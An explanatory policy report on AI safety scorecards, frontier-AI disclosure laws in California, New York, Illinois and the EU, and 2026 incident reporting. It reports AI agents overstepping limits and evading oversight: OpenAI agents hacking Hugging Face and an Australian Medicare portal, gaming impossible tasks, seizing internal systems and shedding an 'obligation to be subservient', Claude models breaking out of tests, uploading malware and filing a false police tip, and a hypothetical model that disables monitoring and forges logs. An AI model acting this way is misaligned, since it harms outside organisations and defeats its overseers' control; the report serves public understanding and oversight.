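The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, grades what companies do as well as what they disclose. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a company questionnaire. The index has 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded each company from A to F in each area and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept each expert's grades confidential.

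Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Expert judgement can catch things that yes-or-no questions miss. In the Stanford index, OpenAI got the point for risk thresholds because it had published them. The institute's reviewers wanted OpenAI to make those thresholds measurable and to end its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisory group. But readers can't retrace how the reviewers reached a grade, whereas they can with OpenAI's scored report. Some reviewers have also campaigned on catastrophic risk for years. David Krueger, for example, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. A company that considers such risks exaggerated would say that the reviewers had marked it down for disagreeing with them.

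Two of the institute's six areas, information sharing and safety frameworks, are close enough to the subject of the Stanford index to compare with it. The last column of the table gives Wang, Huang and colleagues' scores for the White House promise to report publicly. Only four of these companies had made that promise.

| Company | Wan and colleagues, 2025 (out of 100) | Future of Life Institute, information sharing, 2026 | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks, 2026 | White House promise on public reporting, end of 2024 |
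|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ | B− | 100% |
| Google | 41 | B− | C | 86% |
| OpenAI | 35 | B− | C+ | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D− | F | – |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | C− | 71% |
| Alibaba | 26 | D | D− | – |
| Mistral | 18 | D− | F | – |
| xAI | 14 | D | D | – |

Anthropic leads in every column, which is some evidence that the scorecards measure something real. They differ most in how highly they rate it. Anthropic has a perfect score for public reporting but disclosed less than half of what the Stanford researchers asked for. Meta's scores of 71 percent and 31 points show a similar gap. A loosely worded promise is easier to satisfy than 100 detailed questions about one model.

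DeepSeek is the clearest case of a real disagreement over rank. The Stanford researchers placed it just above Meta and well above xAI, while the Future of Life Institute's reviewers placed it near the bottom. The institute found that DeepSeek had no published safety framework and recommended that it set up and publicise a whistleblower policy. Both judgements can be right, because DeepSeek publishes far more about how it trains its models than about their dangers.

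xAI's better position in the institute's columns may be partly a matter of dates. The Stanford team scored Grok 3, which xAI released before it began publishing model cards, while the institute's evidence ran to June 2026.

A framework's grade depends on both what the company promises and how clearly it writes. Anthropic's framework received the highest grade four months after the company dropped its promise to pause, and the reviewers urged it to restore the promise. They also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

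Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed what 13 AI developers had published about the effects of their models. It did not rank the companies, and reported progress only for "practice leaders" and for the rest of the field. The leaders had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and violations of their policies, and the others had made limited progress. The public still could not tell how common serious incidents were. Grading whole groups shows where the industry is weak but puts no pressure on any particular company.

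### What a score leaves out

A company could score 100 on the Stanford index by perfectly documenting a dangerous model. The institute's grades are broader, but according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), even they do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

The Stanford researchers also count only what the public can see. A developer that gave METR its internal records, or gave a government tester a model without safeguards, would earn at most a point or two for reporting that it had done so. This limit matters more as companies disclose more in confidence, and Partnership on AI observes that both new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly send information through private channels. Public scores could therefore fall while regulators become better informed, or the reverse.

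The researchers also cannot easily check whether an answer is true. They judge whether it is specific and complete enough to earn the point, but without access to IBM's accounts, for example, they cannot confirm that its model cost $10 million.

Companies can also tailor their answers to the indicators. In 2025 the team supplied sample answers for the first time, and IBM copied their format in almost every one of its own. This isn't necessarily bad, since standard answers are easier to compare. But some points are very easy to earn. All 13 companies won the points for publishing their terms of use and a log of changes to the model. Companies can also earn points by admitting they don't do something, as one did by disclosing that it let no outsider test its model. A company can therefore raise its score by reporting carefully, without changing its practices.

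Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Part of the gap exists because a company can reveal things in its own report that no outsider could find. To see whether the companies also differed in openness, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5. The first group does seem more open, but the difference is much smaller than the gap in total scores.

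The Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, and one of the researchers took a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed both facts and says that the partnerships did not affect the results and that the scores were final before the researcher left.

### Whether rankings change what companies do

The best evidence that the index has changed companies' behaviour comes from 2024, when the researchers first asked companies for reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounted for about half the points scored by AI21 Labs and Writer. Some companies created internal procedures for preparing the reports. The 2025 edition also prompted some new disclosures about how developers protect their models from theft. Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough to earn the point for this, although they had cited security when withholding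 other information.

All this evidence comes from the people who run the index. They are well placed to know why a company added a disclosure, because they discussed it with the company's staff, but they also have an interest in believing that their work matters. A stronger test would compare ranked companies with similar unranked ones.

Some of the gains did not last. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of training its model. A year later it withheld all three and still came third. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 percent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to write reports, compared with 30 percent in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped writing them, although it discussed its scores with the researchers at length. A ranking seems to work best on companies that already want to appear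 open, as one would expect if their customers reward it.

It is less clear whether the Future of Life Institute's index influenced Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth in summer 2026 after publishing a more detailed safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also updated their frameworks, and the institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. Meta may therefore have been responding to the law rather than to its grade.

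Disclosure about training data should make it easier to separate the effect of ranking companies from the effect of regulating them. Companies have scored badly on this kind of disclosure in all three editions of the Stanford index, so ranking alone has done little to improve it. The European Union now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues matched their questions to the EU's template, and they expect the requirement to raise scores from the next edition onwards.

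## What the law requires developers to disclose

Public rankings have done little to make companies describe their training data, and they do not count what a company tells a government in confidence. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to describe their training data publicly and to disclose information to government in confidence. California has had its own rules for frontier developers since January 2026, and New York's law and parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The three American laws require a developer to write down how it handles catastrophic risk, publish part of that account, and send another part to officials, and they make it liable for false statements. They let the developer decide how safe a model has to be.

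### The four laws side by side

The American statutes share most of their wording. California's SB 53 came first, and the definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match it almost word for word. New York's legislators first passed a stricter bill, then amended it to bring it closer to California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, uses the same definitions but also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which California and New York do not.

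The EU's AI Act covers many more companies, because it applies to general-purpose models well below the frontier. Their developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to meet these duties. A company that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

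| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500m | Same, for models built or used in New York | Same as California | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market; stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Public | Safety framework; report with each new model | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Training-data summary; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed to manage risk |
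| Government only | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Same, plus a registration statement | Same as New York | Technical documentation on request; under the code, full framework and model report |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone may die or suffer serious injury imminently | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
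| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same, but the auditor sees the full text | Public summaries may omit sensitive material; officials must protect trade secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
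| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The Illinois penalties are those in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as the bill stood before final passage.

The European and Californian rules differ far more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. California can seek at most $1 million for one violation, while a company with $50 billion in annual turnover could face a European fine of $1.5 billion.

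New York's regulator has more discretion than California's. In California, a large developer chooses its own reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use and informs the state. In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services has to agree to the schedule. That office can also write rules that add reporting or publication duties without a new vote of the legislature. Large developers each pay a proportional share of the office's costs. A large developer that operates in the state without a current registration statement can owe $1,000 a day. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened and that the state's attorney general announced an enforcement team on 17 November.

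### SB 53 clause by clause

SB 53, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), first requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The statute sets no minimum for any of them. If a company published a page of generalities, the Attorney General could argue that it did not comply, but would have little in the text to measure it against. New York requires a description "in detail", which gives its officials a slightly clearer standard to apply.

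A company can also choose which promises go into the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it dropped its promise to pause from that policy. A developer that divides its policies this way can put its boldest promises in a document it may have no legal duty to follow, although it still cannot legally lie about them.

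Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish basic facts when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, how much outsiders were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this is enough. The developer's own framework explains how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so a company that releases many small updates has some control over how often it reports.

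When a company redacts one of these documents, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full version for five years, which allows a prosecutor to compare the two versions later.

Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, normally every three months.

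The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and its four parts matter because no reporting deadline starts unless an event fits one of them:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
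- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights, however capable the model, until someone is hurt as a result. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers use a wider definition, which also covers thefts of weights that damage property. The law therefore protects employees who report some thefts that the company itself does not have to report.

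### How a voluntary claim becomes a legal risk

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Both bans also cover statements outside the documents the law requires, such as those in interviews, blog posts or answers to senators.

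Suppose the chief executive of a large developer says on a podcast that a person watches every long-running agent the company uses internally. No law requires the company to monitor its agents this way or to talk about it. Before 2026, a false claim exposed the company to bad press and perhaps a case under general laws against deceptive business practices. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can now ask for the monitoring records. If they show that nobody was watching at weekends, the claim was false. It also concerned the management of catastrophic risk if an unwatched agent could have escaped the company's control and caused damage on the scale the law describes. The company could defend itself by showing that the executive spoke in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who relied on a careful but mistaken internal report would probably meet both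 conditions, but one who had received a memo about the weekend gap would not. The penalty could reach $1 million, and repeating the claim in ten interviews might multiply it because the law does not define how to count violations.

The company could have avoided this risk by not mentioning its monitoring on the podcast, so the ban on misleading statements gives lawyers a reason to cut specific claims, much as securities law does. But a large developer cannot avoid the subject entirely, because it has to publish a framework and a summary of its risk assessments. The ban is most useful for these required disclosures.

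The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the clause that sets penalties names only large developers.

California already treats developers' public assurances as evidence under older laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites statutes on unfair competition and nuisance. It contrasts the company's assurances of strict control with warning signs that the company allegedly missed.

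### One model from training to release

For example, a large developer with engineers in San Francisco, New York and Chicago might plan to start training a model on 10 January 2028, when all four laws will be fully in force. By then, its safety framework must already be on its website. It also needs current registration statements in New York and Illinois, because neither state lets a large developer build or operate a frontier model there without one. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the training will pass 10²⁵ operations, which it will know before starting a run this large.

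A hypothetical company finishes training a model in March. In April its staff find that the model can break into well-defended networks, and its engineers begin using the model for their daily work. None of the American laws requires the company to tell the public. It must follow its own framework's rules for deciding on extensive internal use, and it must include its risk assessment in the next summary for each of the three states. If it reports at the end of each quarter, the states receive the assessment in early July. A company that has signed the European code must also keep assessing the model's risks throughout development.

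In June, during ordinary engineering work, the model switches off a monitoring program and writes a false log entry to hide it. Nobody is hurt, but this is still a critical safety incident if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The company must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours of reasonably believing that such an incident has occurred, and California within 15 days of discovering it. If the staff who review the episode decide that the risk has not materially increased, they will send no incident report, and officials may never learn that the staff had to decide.

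The model goes on sale on 12 September. The company must publish its release report by then, with the risk summaries in machine-readable form for Illinois. A separate California law, described in CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires it to post documentation of the training data before Californians can use the model. In Europe it must publish a summary of that data, and under the code it must give the Commission's AI Office a full report on the model's risks.

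Later, an independent auditor checks whether the company has complied with Illinois's rules on frameworks and reports. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may insist on keeping them on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The company must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, by which time the model may have been in use inside the company for a year.

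### Models that never go on sale

If the company in this example had decided in August to keep the model for itself, it would not have had to publish a release report in any of the three states. Officials would still have received the quarterly summaries and any incident report, and the auditor could still have checked whether the company followed its framework for internal use.

How much those summaries contain depends mostly on what the developer chose to assess. California requires a summary of "any assessment" but does not prescribe a test. A developer would break the law by skipping checks it promised in its framework, but if it promised only a brief review, it would have to summarize only that review.

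Internal models may need more attention than this, because companies often run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that these models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan suspected that missing safeguards had contributed to some of that year's incidents, without naming any, and thought that companies' published tests might not represent how they actually used the models. If that is right, a release report can be accurate about the product and still mislead readers about the months before its release. Companies have a good reason to remove safeguards in sealed tests of a model's abilities, but such tests are a much narrower use than everyday engineering.

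European law is less clear about models that a company never sells. Most of the AI Act's duties depend on placing a model on the market, and its explanatory recitals exempt some purely internal use. The same passage says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but a company could argue that a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain.

The states could learn more from the confidential summaries by pooling them. New York's office may share its reports on internal use with other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a platform that financial regulators already share. That would help states with no frontier AI law, but each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

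### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which scholars wrote for the governor with the guiding phrase "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, present this approach as a way to ease the dilemma between regulating too early and too late. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies can check that evidence, and legislators can use it to learn what to regulate and write better rules later.

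Requiring disclosure is a sensible response to uncertainty if the evidence arrives in time and somebody can check it. SB 53 does much more to require disclosure than to help anyone check it, since it gives officials no right to test a model. Illinois's auditors can verify more because they see internal records. But their main task is to determine whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, and a company can comply with a poor framework.

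Ziosi and colleagues leave several questions to the officials who implement the law, including which companies it should cover. Computing power is easy to define, but developers keep learning to do more with less. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model, released in December 2024, imply roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a small fraction of California's threshold, yet the model competed with some of the best American ones. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though only the Legislature can change them. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify which companies the definitions cover.

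Officials also have to decide how much detail to expect in a framework. A precise promise is easier to enforce, but it can go out of date within months. If the state accepts vague frameworks in the first years, companies will reasonably take those as the standard.

The Office of Emergency Services must also sort incident reports, which both companies and the public can submit. It must review the companies' reports but is not required to review the public's. If it sets a low threshold for serious attention, trivial faults could overwhelm a small staff, but with a high threshold it could miss a series of minor failures that together point to a dangerous model.

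The public will see little of this evidence. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual report on incidents, but it can include only anonymized and aggregated information. The law may cover as few as five companies, so a detailed account of one incident could easily identify the developer. The office will therefore have to leave out most details or risk revealing more than it is supposed to.

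### What anyone knows about compliance so far

Outsiders can check whether a framework or a release report exists, and the largest American developers have published both. The quarterly summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot check them. California's first annual report was not yet due in early December 2026, so there was no official count of incidents. California does not publish a list of the developers that SB 53 covers, but New York will publish a list of registered developers.

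The clearest public accusation under SB 53 concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having high capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model with that rating, and that OpenAI released the model without them. If so, OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework, and SB 53 penalises developers for that.

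OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to act independently over long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no sign of the second ability. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it would clarify it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had campaigned for SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous.

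If OpenAI's reading is right, it released the model lawfully, and outsiders misread a badly written rule. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition. Outsiders can read the published rule, but they cannot see the tests behind that judgement. A court could order OpenAI to produce them if the Attorney General sued, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53.

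Even a state with subpoena power may struggle to obtain such records. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California has accused OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

### Paperwork, secrets and compelled speech

Many critics think these laws produce documents instead of safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasts SB 53 with the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, which required reasonable safety protocols and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York later removed that standard. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's law had also become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

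AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the laws as the right place to start, because AI changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules and because the laws hold developers to their safety commitments. A list of tests written into law in 2023 would indeed include some that every leading model now passes, but the original New York bill did not depend on such a list. A duty to act reasonably can adapt to new technology, as it does in most accident law, although companies would not know exactly what it required until courts had decided some cases. The critics are right that the present statutes punish a company for breaking a good commitment without requiring it to make one. The best reply is that even a bad commitment is public, so legislators can quote it when they argue for a stricter law.

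Companies also object that disclosure exposes trade secrets. The laws in the three states let companies redact trade secrets and initially decide for themselves what counts as one. The objection is therefore stronger against California's separate law on training data, which has no general exemption for trade secrets. xAI sued to block that law in December 2025, arguing that its choice of data was valuable because competitors did not know it, and that forced publication would take its property without compensation.

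xAI's other main argument was that the law compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment. American courts usually let a state require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, but are stricter when the state makes them express opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X, Musk's social network, against parts of a Californian law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The judges thought that this forced companies to take positions on disputed questions. California can answer that the sources and size of a training set are facts about a product. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the training-data law while the case continued, having found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

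SB 53 is easier to defend than the training-data law against a trade-secrets challenge, but may be harder to defend against a First Amendment challenge over compelled speech. It requires a company to give its own assessment of catastrophic risk, which is partly an opinion on a question that experts dispute. But a company can describe its tests and results without endorsing anyone else's view of the danger, and governments have long required drug makers to report their judgements about side effects. If courts fully accepted the compelled-speech argument, much ordinary safety reporting would also be at risk.

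Businesses also complain that they must follow a different law in every state. Two law firms disagree about how much the laws differ. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. For now, the text of the laws supports Davis Wright Tremaine's reading. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, and none of the three laws forbids what another requires. The burden is mostly extra filing, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford. It could grow if New York uses its power to write new rules or if more states pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but describes them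 as part of an emerging agreement that developers should publish safety frameworks.

### Brussels, Washington and Sacramento in December 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The four months since enforcement began are a short time for a Commission investigation. The Commission's case against X under the EU's law on online platforms took two years from the opening of proceedings to the first fine.

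Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It rejected the transparency and copyright chapters and called parts of the code harmful to innovation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. Signing gives a company a clearer way to show compliance, so Meta must persuade the Commission by other means. The Act still applies to Meta's models, so refusing to sign does not exempt the company from the Act's disclosure requirements. A company can also limit its exposure to European rules by selling less there. GovAI researchers noted in June 2026 that frontier companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and Britain, or not at all.

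The federal government had no comparable law in early December, and it has opposed the states' laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out, so companies should assume they have to comply until a court or Congress decides otherwise. All three states have prepared for a federal rule. California and New York can let companies use an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents, while Illinois would accept an equivalent federal system in place of its whole act if that system also required independent audits.

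In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it would set a federal minimum and recognise recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in its own right. Their newsletter, *Transformer*, described two other proposals on 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed.

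California may act sooner. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors inside companies, shutdown powers and wider incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues report that the state published sweeping proposals in November, including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), one existing state law sets up a voluntary system of accredited auditors and another will register AI auditors from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire one. Moses adds that new California laws usually take effect the following January. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally apply from 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators voted to treat it as urgent.

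## Telling people when a model has caused harm

California's proposals for wider incident reporting came after a summer in which AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems. Incident disclosure means telling the people affected, the authorities or the public that a model caused harm or nearly did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026, often weeks or months after they happened. Some of the delay was because companies kept quiet about what they knew, but much of it was because they hadn't noticed what their models were doing. Legal deadlines for reporting don't start until a company knows about an incident.

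### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents went looking for the answers instead of solving the problems. They guessed that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives this sequence:

- **26 May:** Agents in training reach the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended. Around the same time, an internal team notices some of this activity.
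- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop.
- **5 July:** After an internal system crashes, staff find that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shuts it down and rebuilds it, and resumes the hacking tests on 7 July.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the attack.
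- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and calls the company. The two realise that they are probably investigating the same attack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the break-in ended, stated that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. It also listed the company's repairs and advised customers to change their access keys.

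OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it discovered that its own agents were involved in the break-in, and it told the public the next day. But the discovery came nine days after the break-in began, and staff had seen warning signs since May. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier.

Someone who read only OpenAI's first public statement could easily have concluded that the company had caught its own models during the break-in. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the break-in had ended six days earlier, and OpenAI needed information from Hugging Face to connect the two. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face announced the attack.

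OpenAI added to its account in stages. On 28 July it explained that the "pre-release model" in its first statement was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and disclosed that its models had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) compared this seven-bullet update with the 23-page report that Hugging Face published at about the same time with OpenAI's help. The August report was far more candid than either of OpenAI's earlier statements, because it described the missed warnings and gave a timeline to the minute.

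Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, did not think OpenAI had acted with malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked for the details of the hack, so that others could study it, and for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

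### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 19 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public heard about it two months after hearing about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After one Australian agency's site denied it access to non-public data, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

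Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

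The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September after a phone call with Altman. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that the way it did so was unacceptable, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). An inquiry would consider whether the company could face criminal charges, and why Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. The government said the agent had seen no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the material as "not particularly sensitive".

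Australians learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it and at least 29 more to tell the agency, and the government then took 14 days to tell the public. The government's delay was partly because officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. But the tabled messages also show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

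OpenAI can fairly call its email substantive, since it described the flaw, listed what the model had read and offered a briefing with evidence. Security researchers often report flaws to inboxes of this kind, but they have usually only found a weakness, whereas OpenAI's agent had exploited this one. OpenAI could also have telephoned the agency, given that its chief executive could speak to the prime minister.

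### OpenAI's growing list

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their findings from an abandoned German website where OpenAI's agents had been posting messages. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

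OpenAI published the rules on 16 September with reports on six incidents. It also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one incident in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". A month later the list had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of those four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

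According to California's complaint against OpenAI, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), by mid-November the company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had acknowledged more than 80 to the state's investigators. Some of the unpublished cases may be trivial, or OpenAI may still be checking them or need to give affected organisations time to repair their systems. Outsiders cannot judge these explanations without at least a one-line description of each case.

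Eighty incidents are a tiny proportion of billions of runs, but one of them was the Hugging Face hack, and a company that runs billions of tests has to expect rare events. The total includes only the incidents that OpenAI's searches have found. Searching harder will probably raise the number even if the company's models behave better, so a growing list is poor evidence that a company is becoming less safe.

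### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. By 9 September it had described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

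In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned rather than blaming the setup alone, because the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Those cases do not include a further incident that the British government's testers reported.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that during tests and ordinary internal use, Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

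In the most awkward case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, and it apparently did no harm. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the police nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time or put suspicion on an innocent person, and only the police could have judged whether this one had.

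Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and called this the first known breakout by Google's AI.

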